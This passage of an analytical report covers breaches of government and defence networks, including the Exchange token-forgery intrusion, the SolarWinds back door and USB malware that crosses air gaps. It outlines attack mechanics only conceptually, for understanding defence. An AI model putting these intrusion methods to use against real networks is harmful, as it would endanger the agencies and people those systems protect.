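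In other cases, approved tools are missing or worse than commercial ones. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025) reviewed seven earlier investigations of unapproved messaging in the US Defense Department. Some staff sent home at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic used unauthorised video apps and their own laptops and phones because parts of the department were not ready for so much remote work. Others chose outside messaging services that looked secure, although department policy specifically rules out apparent security as an excuse.

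The department's then-acting chief information officer conceded that its tools still did not fully meet military commands' need to exchange unclassified messages securely with coalition partners. The seven investigations had produced 48 recommendations, and 22 were still open in September 2025. More training would help with some of the problem, but an officer who has no approved way to message an ally will probably use an unapproved one.

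### The Signal messages of March 2025

The department's best-known case involved Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had plenty of approved equipment. On 15 March 2025 US forces struck the Houthi movement in Yemen. Hegseth, the vice president and other senior officials had been discussing the operation in a group chat on Signal, a commercial app that encrypts messages between users' phones. The national security adviser had invited the editor of *The Atlantic* to the group, and the editor later published the chat.

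The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) traced part of what Hegseth wrote to an email marked Secret and not for release to foreigners, which the commander of the operation had sent him the night before. At 11:44 the next morning, about two hours before the strikes began, Hegseth used his personal phone to send the group operational details, including the number of piloted aircraft and their strike times. Before and during the strikes he was in a secure room at his home with an aide whose job was to connect him to senior officials over classified or unclassified channels.

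Hegseth could therefore have sent the same details on a classified system. He probably chose Signal because the rest of the group was already using it on their phones. Eight officials told investigators that he had created other Signal groups in which he and others allegedly discussed official business, according to News From The States.

Encryption protects a Signal message as it travels between phones, but it doesn't help if the wrong person is on the member list or one of the phones has spyware. The airman at Misawa made much the same kind of addressing mistake as the national security adviser, but on a closed network, where the unintended readers could only be colleagues.

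It isn't clear whether this case counts as a spill of classified information. Hegseth, who declined an interview, said in a written statement that he had used "non-specific general details" from the classified email in an unclassified summary. The inspector general agreed that, as defense secretary, he has the authority to declassify his department's information, but found that he had broken the rules on personal phones and unapproved apps. The inspector general also found that some of the details matched what the military had classified as Secret, and that sending them had put the mission and the pilots at risk.

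A tally of classified messages would probably omit this one but might include the condolence call. Overclassification inflates such tallies, and a powerful sender's discretion can reduce them. According to a passage quoted by DefenseScoop, the inspector general made no recommendation about Hegseth's own use of Signal because it was "only one instance of an identified, DOD-wide issue".

### Sixty thousand messages from Microsoft's cloud

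Nobody has shown that hackers broke into Clinton's server. Comey said the FBI had found no direct evidence of it but would not expect to, given the skill of the likely attackers. The FBI also never reviewed certain thumb drives, although a 2016 draft FBI memo had called for this as part of a complete investigation, as Richardson reported in *Clinton Email Investigation Omitted One Crucial Piece of Evidence, Declassified Report Finds* (2025). Foreign hackers did get into the personal accounts of people she wrote to, which let them take messages to and from her without breaking into her server.

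In 2014 and 2015, hackers whom US officials linked to Russia got into the unclassified email systems of the State Department and the White House. A theft in 2023 is much better documented, in the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts that investigated major incidents. By 2023, the State Department's unclassified email was in Exchange Online, a service run on Microsoft's computers.

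When someone logs in to a service like this, an identity system checks the password and issues a token, a short digital record of who the user is, signed with a secret key. The mail server checks the signature and opens the mailbox. Anyone who has the key can sign tokens for any user and open that user's mailbox without a password or a second login check.

A hacking group known as Storm-0558, which the board considered affiliated with China, had obtained such a key. Microsoft had created it in 2016 and intended to retire it in March 2021, but did not. The company replaced keys of this type by hand, and stopped replacing them altogether in 2021 after the process led to a major outage. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software made the mail service for organisations accept it too, which gave the hackers access to almost any Exchange Online mailbox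 in the world. Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how they got the key, but had not established this by the time the board finished its report in March 2024.

The hackers used this enormous access selectively. They read mail from 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including:

- Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, whose department controls exports of advanced technology to China
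- Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador in Beijing
- Daniel Kritenbrink, the State Department's senior official for East Asia
- Don Bacon, a member of Congress

The hackers had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The department found 13 compromised accounts, an average of around 4,600 messages each. If classified information was as common in these messages as in Clinton's, about 220 of them would have contained some. This is only a guess, because her mail came from the very top of the department and people writing in 2023 had her case as a warning.

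The State Department was the first victim to notice. It paid for a more expensive Microsoft licence that included a log of each time someone opened mail items, and its security staff had written an alert, called "Big Yellow Taxi", to look for odd patterns in that log. The alert went off on 16 June 2023, a day after the staff first saw something strange. The activity could have been normal, and the alert had been wrong before, but they investigated anyway and called Microsoft the same day. The Commerce Department found out a week later, when Microsoft told it that hackers were in its mail.

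Microsoft cancelled the key on 24 June. Almost immediately, the hackers began sending phishing emails to try to get back into the same mailboxes, which suggests they still wanted the mail.

The State Department could have lost these messages even if it had run its own computers perfectly, because the weaknesses were Microsoft's. An air gap would have helped, because an attacker can't use a forged token without connecting to the mail server. But Exchange Online accepts connections from the internet so that staff can read their mail wherever they are, which travelling diplomats need to do.

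### What the mail tells a rival before a negotiation

Some of the 13 accounts belonged to people preparing for Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing. The formal instructions for such a trip are usually classified, but much of the work of arranging it is not.

In a hypothetical negotiation, an American delegation wants the other side to restart talks between the two countries' militaries. Its classified instructions make this the main goal and allow it to offer to ease some visa restrictions in return. On unclassified email, a press officer circulates a draft statement welcoming the return of military talks. A scheduler asks for an interpreter who knows naval vocabulary. Someone in the consular section asks how many extra visa interviews the embassy could handle by September. An aide writes that the secretary has to leave by four o'clock on the second day and would like something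 to announce before he goes.

A rival who reads all four messages can guess the goal, the likely concession and the deadline, even though no single message gives away the instructions. Its negotiators can then say nothing about military talks until early afternoon on the second day and ask for more than visas. They also know whom to approach, since the list of people copied on each draft shows who has a say in it. Mail between departments might also reveal a disagreement, for instance if commerce officials object to a promise that diplomats want to make.

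Such guesses can be wrong, as could guesses from the transport squadron's records. Staff draft statements for outcomes they don't expect, and the delegation's real limits may never appear in unclassified mail. An analyst also has only days to work, because the messages lose most of their value once the meeting is over. Governments learn a lot about each other's aims from public speeches and from the embassies' talks about the agenda. No public evidence shows that the stolen mail affected what happened in Beijing.

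The timing, though, suited the hackers well. They had been reading mail since the middle of May, and Blinken arrived on 18 June for a two-day visit. By 19 June, the State Department had established that the hackers had been in the accounts of people supporting the trip.

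## Weapons, logistics and intelligence work on unclassified systems

In January and February 2018, hackers took 614 gigabytes of data from the unclassified network of a company that did undersea warfare research for the US Navy. Ellen Nakashima and Paul Sonne (2018) described the theft in a Washington Post article, *China hacked a Navy contractor and secured a trove of highly sensitive data on submarine warfare*. Their sources, US officials who spoke anonymously, did not name the company but blamed China's Ministry of State Security, a civilian spy agency.

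### The Sea Dragon files

The stolen files covered hundreds of mechanical and software systems. They included sensor data, information about the encryption systems in submarine radio rooms, and the electronic warfare library of the Navy's submarine development unit. Some concerned Sea Dragon, a closely held project that the Defense Department had described publicly only as combining an existing weapon with an existing Navy platform. The Post reported that the theft included plans for a supersonic anti-ship missile that submarines could carry by 2020.

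The officials said the material could count as classified once somebody combined it, another example of the aggregation problem. In a hypothetical case, a drawing of a mounting bracket gives the width of whatever it holds, a test schedule lists a submarine and a month, and a cable specification identifies a launch computer. A different supplier needs each document, and none of them mentions a secret missile. Someone with all three could work out which weapon the Navy was fitting to which submarine, and roughly when.

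Nobody at the company was in a good position to stop this. Contractors have no authority to classify new information. They follow guides written by government officials, which mostly deal with one fact at a time. The Navy officials who could have judged the whole collection probably never saw it in one place, because a customer receives particular reports and drawings, not the contractor's entire file server.

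The Navy ordered a wider review later that year. The resulting *Secretary of the Navy Cybersecurity Readiness Review* (2019) concluded that foreign hackers had breached important contractors and their suppliers and stolen their designs, to an extent the Navy did not yet fully understand. It also criticised the Navy's reliance on companies to report their own weaknesses and losses, since a company may fail to notice a theft or have commercial reasons to play it down.

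### Rules for contractors

A standard Defense Department contract clause already set security rules for this kind of data. Companies had until 31 December 2017 to adopt NIST SP 800-171, a list of security requirements for controlled unclassified information on non-government systems, and had to report cyber incidents within 72 hours of discovering them. The Sea Dragon theft came in the two months after the December deadline.

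The version of SP 800-171 that the department uses has 110 requirements. Companies must, for example, make users prove their identity with more than a password, keep logs of activity and limit who can open sensitive files. These measures make a network harder to break into but leave it connected. Many companies move their controlled files into an enclave, a separately protected part of the network, partly to save money. If only 40 of its employees handle the files, a firm with 300 employees can build the enclave for those 40 and leave most of its other computers outside the rules.

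For years the department mostly took companies' word that they complied. A company could meet the 2017 deadline with a written plan to fix what was missing. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is meant to replace some of that trust with inspections. The department announced it in 2019, redesigned it in 2021 and began putting it into contracts on 10 November 2025.

| Level | Information the company holds | Requirements | Who checks | Scheduled start in contracts |
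|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Routine contract information | 15 | The company | November 2025 |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The company, or for most contracts an outside assessor | November 2025 for self-checks, November 2026 for outside assessors |
| 3 | Controlled information on the most sensitive programmes | The same 110, plus 24 | Government assessors | November 2027 |

On that schedule, outside assessments started to become a normal condition of winning contracts less than a month ago, in November 2026. The programme should cover all relevant contracts from November 2028. The department expects about 118,000 of some 338,000 companies to eventually need an outside Level 2 assessment, and about 3,400 to need Level 3.

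Level 3 comes closest to addressing the weaknesses exposed by the 2018 Sea Dragon theft. The department's guidance tells officials to consider it where one system holds a large compilation of controlled information, and one of its 24 extra requirements is physical or logical isolation. But the requirement will not appear in contracts until almost ten years after the theft, and logical isolation can consist of firewall settings alone.

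Audits give good evidence that self-reporting failed. For *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks and Systems* (2019), the Defense Department's inspector general tested a small group of contractors. They did not consistently apply the required controls, including strong passwords and multifactor authentication, and contracting offices often did not know which companies held controlled information.

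A later legal case involved a self-assessment that was far too high. The Defense Department scores compliance with SP 800-171 on a scale from −203 to 110. According to the Justice Department, MORSE Corp, a Massachusetts contractor, gave itself 104 in January 2021. A consultant told the company in July 2022 that its real score was −142, but the company did not correct the figure until June 2023, after receiving a subpoena. In 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle.

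It is harder to say whether certification will reduce theft. An outside assessor would presumably have caught a gap of 246 points. But assessors visit every three years, and a patient state hacker may get past all 110 controls. The inspector general also found in January 2025 that the department had not properly carried out its process for authorising the assessors. The audits so far measure compliance, and learning how much compliance helps will take some years of attacks on certified companies.

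### A breach of public information at the CIA

Agencies also run unclassified systems of their own, so contractors' security is only part of the problem. In November 2026 news organisations reported a breach of one that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) use for open-source intelligence, the analysis of public and commercially available material. The New York Times published the first account, which The Straits Times also ran as *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026). It relied on unnamed officials and other people familiar with the matter.

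The closest thing to official confirmation came from two anonymous officials. One from the CIA said there had been "a disruption to an unclassified network" and that the issue was resolved, according to Inquisitr's *CIA suffers cyberattack that exposed unclassified data, AP reports* (2026). That statement does not mention hackers or stolen data. The other official, from ODNI, said no critical capabilities or classified systems had been disrupted. The CIA declined to comment to several news organisations.

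Other unnamed sources told the Times that the breach had exposed some unclassified information and had also affected the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery. The person who spoke to Starks (2026) for *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* called the exposure limited. Nobody has said publicly which data the hackers reached, and Associated Press' *An unclassified CIA system was breached in a cyberattack, AP source says* (2026) also reported that this was unclear.

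On 24 November investigators did not know who was responsible, although some early signs pointed to China, including the apparent use of Artex, an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer had released earlier in the year. By 4 December, the Times was reporting that hackers tied to China were "most likely responsible" for several recent intrusions, as quoted in Political Wire's *China Hacked Several U.S. Agencies* (2026). Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026) reports that officials were "quite confident" about the open-source system in particular.

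Artex alone is weak evidence. It has been publicly available since July, and researchers have linked it to scores of attacks on businesses around the world, so anyone could have used it. The officials became more confident after investigating the breaches, and they may have better evidence that they have not published. Beijing routinely denies such accusations.

### Why the searches matter

A foreign government can read newspapers and buy satellite pictures without hacking the CIA. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told Starks that the value of a hack is in seeing how the agencies use this material, because analysts' searches reveal their priorities and blind spots.

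An analyst might look up the movements of two cargo ships, order daily commercial pictures of a small harbour, and search for three engineers who work at a company nearby. A foreign intelligence officer who saw those requests would already know where her own country's ships were, but she would learn that the United States suspected something about the company. If the requests began two days after a private meeting there, she might also suspect that someone at the meeting had talked, or that someone had listened through a phone. She could then move the cargo and start looking for the source.

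A lack of searches can also help her. If nobody has looked at a second harbour for a year, it may seem a better place for the next shipment. That would still be a risk, because American analysts may be watching the harbour with spy satellites and keeping the results on a classified network. Analysts also run plenty of routine searches that mean nothing. No source has said that the hackers saw any search records, so this only explains why the breach could have been serious.

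The Times noted that information from commercial data vendors can be highly revealing when combined with other collections. A thief who copied the collected data would also save the cost and trouble of buying and organising it.

Bernstein pointed out that these systems are hard to secure because they have to stay open to the internet. Agencies could avoid some of this exposure by copying public data in bulk to a classified network, perhaps through a data diode, and searching it there. That seems practical for satellite pictures and purchased databases, but it works badly for the live web. If an analyst has only just heard of a social media account, it probably isn't in the copy, so someone has to request it from a connected computer. That request creates the same sort of record the agency was trying to hide.

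### The Air Force's Cloud One

Three days after the first reports on the CIA system, Reuters reported a breach of Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud computing platform (The Straits Times, *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, 2026). Cloud One runs scores of applications on computers belonging to Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. The applications handle pay, personnel records, maintenance and logistics. One tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 locations worldwide, and another combines air defence radar data from across North America.

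The Air Force has not confirmed the breach. It told Reuters that it does not comment on "the security posture, vulnerabilities or operational status" of particular networks. When AFP asked a Defense Department official whether hackers had got in, the official did not specifically deny it but said the department's systems were "safe, secure, and managed 24-7", according to Inquisitr's *Hackers breach Air Force's Cloud One, sources tell Reuters* (2026).

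The other details come from unnamed sources. One told Reuters that the hackers had used a software flaw to reach the control plane, the management tools administrators use to create servers and grant permissions. Someone with that access could in theory check which aircraft were ready to fly or where spare parts were going, but the source did not know whether the hackers had done so. Reuters could not establish who the hackers were, how far they got or whether they stole anything.

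Such records, like the transport squadron's tyre orders, might help an attacker estimate what the Air Force could do next month. They might show, for example, that one base has twenty fighters under repair and another has received a large delivery of missiles. Control-plane access would make the records easier to collect, because an intruder might not have to break into each application separately. How much easier depends on unpublished details, such as whether the applications encrypt their data with keys that the cloud's administrators can't use.

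Reports conflict on how much damage the breach did. *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (Associated Press, 2026) cites a source who called it a minor nuisance that had not affected any mission-critical or classified systems, and said the military had dealt with the threat. But Reuters' sources said the Air Force had paused the transfer of more applications to Cloud One and blocked updates to those already there, which left staff unable to fix newly disclosed software flaws. They also said investigators had called in Cyber Command to assess the damage. According to Inquisitr, NBC News quoted a US official as saying the attack could have exposed sensitive military information.

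Reports also conflict on the dates. The AP's source said the hackers got in early in 2026. Two of Reuters' sources said the breach was discovered during an upgrade in the month or so before 27 November. If both are right, the hackers may have had access for more than six months. Federal News Network reported that contractors found the breach earlier in the year, which would shorten that period.

By 4 December the Air Force was still giving reporters the same statement, and the culprit was still unknown, according to DefenseScoop's *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach* (2026). The officials who linked China to the CIA breach were not reported to have linked it to the Cloud One breach. Nicolas Chaillan, the Air Force's former chief software officer, told DefenseScoop that the service had "no way to even track the incident properly". He has criticised the service's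 security since he left in 2021, but he may not know what monitoring it has now. A long delay before the breach was discovered would support his claim.

### "No classified systems were affected"

Officials said after both breaches that the hackers had not reached classified systems. If that is true, the hackers did not browse SIPRNet for war plans or read reports from the CIA's secret sources on JWICS, which rules out some of the worst outcomes. For people whose lives depend on those networks, this is the most important part of what officials said.

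Navy officials could truthfully have said in 2018 that the Sea Dragon theft involved only unclassified systems. OPM could have said the same about its stolen records on 21.5 million people. Such a statement describes the network that the hackers broke into, but readers may take it as a description of the harm.

A statement that a breach involved "no classified systems" leaves open whether somebody had put classified information on the unclassified one. The person who spoke to Starks made the stronger claim that the breach had involved neither classified networks nor classified information, while the AP's source on Cloud One mentioned only systems. The stronger claim is much harder to check. To check Hillary Clinton's emails for classified information, the FBI had to read every message she handed over and consult several agencies. An agency can't do that for a large database within days of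 finding a breach, so an early assurance that no classified information was involved probably rests on what the system was supposed to hold.

Even the narrower claim usually means only that investigators have found no sign of the hackers on a classified network. That is reassuring if they have complete logs going back to the first intrusion, but much less so if the logs are patchy or the starting date is in doubt, as it is for Cloud One. Early findings can be far off, as OPM's first count of stolen fingerprints was.

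The assurance also does not cover sabotage. An intruder who can change a maintenance record might keep a working aircraft on the ground or send spare parts to the wrong base. No source has reported tampering in Cloud One, but the blocked updates and paused transfers show that a breach can hinder military work even if no one reads a classified document.

A break-in at an internet-connected cloud is poor evidence about the security of SIPRNet, which has different entry points and far fewer connections to the outside. Taylar Rajic of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, drew too much from the breach when she asked DefenseScoop how well the military protects its classified systems if hackers can reach this data so easily. She is right that personnel and logistics data can be valuable to an adversary. Better evidence about classified systems comes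 from cases in which attackers already controlled an unclassified network and had strong reason to go further.

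## Breaches that stopped at the boundary

Governments in Singapore, the Netherlands and the United States have described breaches in which hackers got into an unclassified network but, as far as anyone has said, went no further. These cases are the best public evidence that separation works, though nearly all of it comes from the breached organisations themselves.

### Singapore's internet terminals

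Singapore's defence ministry, MINDEF, provides thousands of dedicated internet terminals on a system called I-net. Its staff use them, and so do former conscripts called back to camp for training, who still have civilian jobs to keep up with. Classified work happens on separate computers with no internet connection. This arrangement probably helps security indirectly, since people with a permitted terminal nearby have less reason to misuse a classified one.

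In early 2017 hackers broke into I-net and took identity card numbers, phone numbers and birth dates, which the system stored to manage accounts. MINDEF (2017) said the attack looked targeted and carefully planned. The ministry added that the real purpose "may have been to gain access to official secrets", but that physical separation had prevented this. Tham (2017) reported that the ministry had ruled out casual hackers, criminal gangs and an inside job, and that this led experts to suspect a foreign government.

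The ministry had better evidence of what the hackers took than of what they wanted. MINDEF's *Oral Reply by 2nd Minister for Defence Mr Ong Ye Kung* (2017) reported 854 victims and said the hackers had been inside for weeks before the ministry noticed on 1 February. The hackers had also hidden their actions and intent, so the ministry may have guessed their aim from their skill. Ong told parliament that the findings would stay confidential. When the ministry first credited network separation with containing the attack, it had found no breach in its other systems but was still checking them.

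The hackers may have wanted the personal details themselves. Someone who knows a serviceman's identity number and birth date can impersonate his bank or unit more convincingly, and some of the 854 may have worked on classified systems. The ministry promised to review how much personal data it kept on internet systems.

### A Dutch research network

In 2023 the Dutch military intelligence service, the MIVD, found Chinese malware on a defence ministry network. The network had fewer than 50 users, who worked on unclassified research projects with two outside institutes, according to SoS-VO's *Chinese Hackers Infect Dutch Military Network With Malware*, which summarises the MIVD's advisory.

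The hackers got in through a flaw in a FortiGate firewall, which sits between a network and the internet. They then installed malware that the Dutch called Coathanger, which survived restarts and software upgrades. They explored the network and copied a list of user accounts from the server that managed logins. According to the advisory, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Spies Hack Dutch Networks With Novel Coathanger Malware*, the damage was "limited because the victim network was segmented from the wider MOD networks".

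The MIVD also called the system "self-contained", according to The Record's *Dutch intelligence finds Chinese hackers spying on secret Defence Ministry network*. Those descriptions would fit either a network with no link to the rest of the ministry or one whose link was blocked by a firewall. The difference matters because these hackers had just broken into a firewall. If only another FortiGate device had separated the research network from the main one, they might have been able to attack that device too.

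Intruders often collect account names before trying to go further, so the hackers may have had plans beyond this small network. But the Dutch report did not make clear what information they were after, according to Brussels Signal's *Chinese spies hacked Dutch defence network last year* (2024).

This was a small part of the campaign. In a follow-up later in 2024, *Ongoing state-sponsored cyber espionage campaign via vulnerable edge devices*, the Dutch cybersecurity centre (NCSC) reported that the same hackers had broken into at least 20,000 FortiGate devices around the world, 14,000 of them in the two months or more before the flaw became public. Their targets included dozens of Western governments and many defence companies. They broke in widely first, and later installed lasting malware on networks they considered relevant.

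Someone had therefore probably looked at the Dutch network and decided that access to it was worth keeping. But hackers with thousands of ways into other organisations may not have tried hard to get from this network to the next. The Dutch agencies thought the hackers might still have access to a significant number of victims. They advised organisations to assume that someone had already broken in, and to limit the damage through segmentation and other measures.

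The Dutch gave outsiders more to check than Singapore did. In the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (2024), Defence Minister Kajsa Ollongren told parliament that the MIVD was publishing a technical report on Chinese hackers' methods for the first time, partly so that other organisations could look for the malware. She blamed a Chinese state actor, citing the MIVD's own intelligence. China's embassy denied involvement, according to Digital Watch's *Netherlands exposes Chinese cyberespionage in military network*. Other victims could compare their infections with the Dutch description of the malware, Coathanger, but could not check whether segmentation had stopped it in the Dutch network.

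### What the SolarWinds hackers read

The SolarWinds campaign of 2020, which also prompted the US courts to check their filing system, affected many more organisations. According to the US government, Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in an update to the company's Orion software. SolarWinds estimated that as many as 18,000 customers downloaded the update between March and June. Its chief executive thought the hackers had actually compromised about 100 companies and a dozen government agencies, according to NPR's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack*.

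Much of what the SolarWinds hackers are known to have read in the agencies was email and calendars. Suderman (2021), in *SolarWinds hackers gained access to high-level Homeland Security emails*, reported that they got into accounts belonging to Chad Wolf, the acting homeland security secretary, and to department staff who hunted for foreign hackers. They also obtained the private schedules of senior Energy Department officials, including the secretary. At the Justice Department, they may have opened about 3 percent of mailboxes.

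Some of this mail would have helped the hackers stay hidden. CISA warned in *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* that they were targeting the accounts of IT staff and people responding to the breach. An intruder who reads those accounts can learn what the defenders have found and when they plan to act. Wolf and other senior officials switched to freshly wiped phones and Signal in the days after the discovery.

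Officials said the hackers had not reached anything classified, but they chose their words carefully. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said that "at this point" his department saw no break-in to its classified systems, according to CRN's *Unclassified Treasury Systems Hit By SolarWinds Hack*. The Department of Justice said it had "no indication that any classified systems were impacted". PubKGroup's *DOE* quotes the Energy Department as saying that the malware was only on business networks and had not affected its essential national security functions, including those of the agency that looks after nuclear weapons.

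### A tampered update with no internet connection

Administrators of an isolated network can also use monitoring software like Orion. If they had carried in a tampered update by hand, it would have put the hackers' code on the network, but the hackers could not have sent it commands or gotten data out.

Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin (2020), in *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details*, took the malicious code apart for the security company FireEye, which had discovered the campaign. In outline, the code worked like this:

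1. It waited 12 to 14 days after installation.
2. It checked that the computer belonged to an organisation's managed network, and that the network was not on a list the hackers wanted to avoid.
3. It tried to look up the internet address of api.solarwinds.com. If that failed, it stopped and tried again at a random later time.
4. If no unwanted security tools were running, it looked up another address, ending in avsvmcloud.com, with the name of the victim's network encoded at the front. The request went to a server the hackers controlled and told them whom they had infected.
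5. Depending on the reply, it kept waiting, shut down permanently or contacted a further server for commands, such as an order to copy files.

On a network with no route to the internet, the code would have failed at the third step every time, and the hackers would not have learned that this copy existed.

Partial isolation would have worked less well. Some organisations stop a server from browsing the web but let it look up internet addresses through an internal machine that passes the requests on. On such a server, the code would have got through the third step, and the fourth would have sent the network's name to the hackers. They could not have issued detailed commands without a web connection, but they would have known their code was running inside the network.

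An update built to destroy data only has to get into a network, so isolation would have given little protection against one. In 2017 the Russian military used tainted software to spread NotPetya, which permanently locked people out of tens of thousands of computers.

No public source confirms that a tampered copy of Orion ran on an isolated network and failed to report back. CISA's instructions covered networks that had the malicious file "with or without beaconing", meaning contact with the hackers' server, but did not name those networks. A copy on a connected network might also have failed to make contact, for instance because the code had detected a security tool it was designed to avoid.

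The hackers could see the names of the networks that contacted them and picked the ones they wanted, so isolation does not explain the difference between 18,000 downloads and about 100 compromised companies.

### The Pentagon's 560 copies

The US Defense Department is the most likely place to find an infected copy of SolarWinds software on an isolated network. David McKeown, its chief information security officer, said at a hearing in April 2021 that the department had 1,500 copies, 560 of them with the back door. He said it had checked all its sensors, sent specialists for a closer look in a few cases, and found no sign that anyone had used the back door. The Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript, *To Receive Testimony on Future Cybersecurity Architectures* (2021), does not show whether any of the 560 copies ran on a classified network.

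The department's connected networks also seem to have escaped, so isolation cannot be the whole explanation. A few days after the discovery, *DoD Looks Into Networks for Signs of Breach Amid SolarWinds Orion Compromise* (Edwards, 2020) relayed a report that there was no sign of a breach on either the classified or the unclassified networks. Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency told the senators that the military had done well because it had centralised control of its networks and could order repairs quickly. That helps to explain the response after December 2020, but not why the hackers apparently left 560 open back doors alone for months before then. They may have feared getting caught, or outgoing traffic filters may have blocked the code.

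Other accounts are hard to reconcile with McKeown's. Dave Frederick, the executive director of US Cyber Command, also said there was no evidence of a compromise, but added that layers of defence had stopped the hackers "from advancing from the toehold they had", according to The Record's *Cyber Command*. The New York Times had reported that the hackers compromised parts of the department, and NPR listed the Pentagon among the victims. Some of this disagreement may be over whether a network counts as compromised once it has the tampered file, or only when there is evidence that somebody used it.

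### Relying on the victims' word

A breached ministry has the best access to the evidence, but also an interest in saying that the damage was small. Even an honest ministry can be wrong early on. In February 2021, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told the Associated Press that the SolarWinds hack had not affected it, then said a few days later that it was still investigating. A former official told the Associated Press that the hack had affected the FAA, and that the FAA had struggled for weeks to work out how many of its servers ran the SolarWinds software.

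Skilled investigators also missed this campaign when they had traces of it. Schneier's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* recounts that the Justice Department detected the intrusion about six months before the public learned of it but did not recognise what it had found. Two security companies, Volexity and Palo Alto Networks, also found signs of the tampered software in 2020 but could not identify the cause. An organisation's report of "no indication" is therefore much weaker evidence when the hackers are this skilled than when they are careless criminals.

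Governments seldom announce classified losses. Doing so would warn the thief that the victim had noticed, and might show other rivals what to look for. The public record therefore probably understates the share of breaches that crossed the boundary. Leaks correct this a little. More than a dozen current and former American officials talked to the Associated Press about SolarWinds, and its report mentioned no theft of classified files. But fewer people would know about such a theft, and they could face prosecution for discussing it.

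### Whether the hackers tried to cross

A boundary also looks strong if nobody attacks it. US agencies called the SolarWinds campaign "an intelligence gathering effort" in a joint statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *DOJ says likely Russian SolarWinds hack affected its email systems*. Hackers gathering intelligence might have been satisfied with a cabinet member's email. None of the official statements in the three cases describes a failed attempt to get into a classified network.

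The SolarWinds hackers probably wanted classified files, since they worked for Russia's foreign intelligence service, which exists to collect secrets. They had up to nine months inside American networks. Greg Conti, a security expert, told Army Times that there was a "nonzero chance" that they had crossed an air gap, perhaps by making a computer's memory chips act as a radio transmitter, but he said he was speculating. The code in the SolarWinds update had no such function, so the hackers would have needed a second program on the isolated machine.

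The attackers may have decided that the classified networks were not worth the effort while so much useful email was easy to get. If so, separation helped deter them by making an attempt harder. But this protection could weaken if agencies secured their email better, because the classified networks would then become relatively more attractive.

Records of failed attempts at a gateway would help show whether the boundary had stopped anyone. A dormant copy of the tampered update on an isolated server would also be good evidence. None of the three governments has published such evidence.

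## Malware carried across air gaps on USB drives

On a network with no route to the internet, the code hidden in the SolarWinds update could have run but could not have contacted the hackers. Anyone who wants files from such a network needs another way to move data across the gap. In almost every known case, hackers have used the USB drives on which staff already carry updates, reports and other files between the isolated network and internet-connected computers.

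### The round trip

Hackers usually start by infecting an internet-connected computer by ordinary means, such as a deceptive email. When someone plugs a USB drive into that computer, the malware copies itself onto the drive, hidden or disguised as something the user expects to find. When the user plugs the drive into an isolated computer, the malware runs there, either automatically through a flaw in Windows or because the user opens the disguised file. It looks for interesting documents and saves copies in a hidden place on the drive. Once the drive is back in the connected computer, the malware there sends the copies to the hackers over the internet.

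The Slovak security company ESET (2021) calls toolsets that work this way "connected frameworks". A few others have no part that connects to the internet and seem to depend on a person who prepares the drive, carries it in, sometimes starts the malware by hand, and takes the results away.

About half of the toolsets that ESET studied can only carry data outwards. Once on the isolated computer, their malware follows instructions that the hackers cannot change, such as copying every document of certain types. The other toolsets can also receive commands from the drive, though most accept only a few, such as copying files whose names match a pattern.

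### Seventeen toolsets in fifteen years

ESET compared all 17 publicly known toolsets of this kind. The oldest sample, from a program called USBStealer, dates from 2005, according to SecurityWeek, but nobody described it publicly until 2014. Four of the 17 came to light in the first half of 2020.

All 17 in ESET's count were built for some form of spying, used USB drives to cross the air gap and attacked computers running Windows. The count includes Stuxnet, which damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, because it also collected information about engineering projects on the computers it infected.

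More than three quarters of the toolsets relied on malicious shortcut files or on autorun, the Windows feature that starts a program when someone plugs in a drive. Over the previous ten years Microsoft had fixed more than ten critical flaws in how Windows handles shortcuts, but such fixes often reach isolated computers late.

ESET attributed all 17 toolsets to advanced persistent threats, which are skilled and patient hacking groups that mostly work for governments. Cybersecurity Help's *17 malicious frameworks target air-gapped networks for espionage* lists DarkHotel, Tropic Trooper and Sednit among the groups. Western governments have identified Sednit as part of Russian military intelligence. Three of the toolsets are known only from leaked CIA documents, which describe them as in use between 2013 and 2016. ESET had no samples of these three.

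### What the count leaves out

ESET's staff argued over what their survey should include. They settled on malware with a hidden offline way to pass data between an isolated computer and the attacker, either in both directions or only outwards. This excludes worms that get onto an isolated network and only copy themselves, and spying malware that gets in but cannot send anything back. The survey therefore cannot show how often malware crosses an air gap but has no way to send data out.

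Each toolset on this list was built to cross an air gap and return with data, but being listed doesn't mean it succeeded. A toolset may have failed against many of its targets, and outsiders rarely learn what it brought back.

The true number of toolsets is probably higher than 17. Security companies discover much new malware through reports that their products send automatically from customers' computers, and isolated computers send none. ESET called this a significant blind spot, and it helps explain why several of the toolsets ran for years before anyone exposed them. It also weakens the finding about Windows. Most office computers run Windows, as do most of the computers these companies monitor, so the absence of known cases on other systems is not much reassurance to an organisation that uses them.

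In 2023 the Russian security company Kaspersky described a campaign it called TetrisPhantom, which targeted governments in Asia and the Pacific through encrypted USB drives. To open such a drive, the user runs a small program stored on an unlocked part of it and enters a password. The hackers had inserted their own code into that program, so unlocking the drive on a new computer also started the malware. The governments were using these drives as a security measure, and a rule against unapproved drives would not have kept the hackers out.

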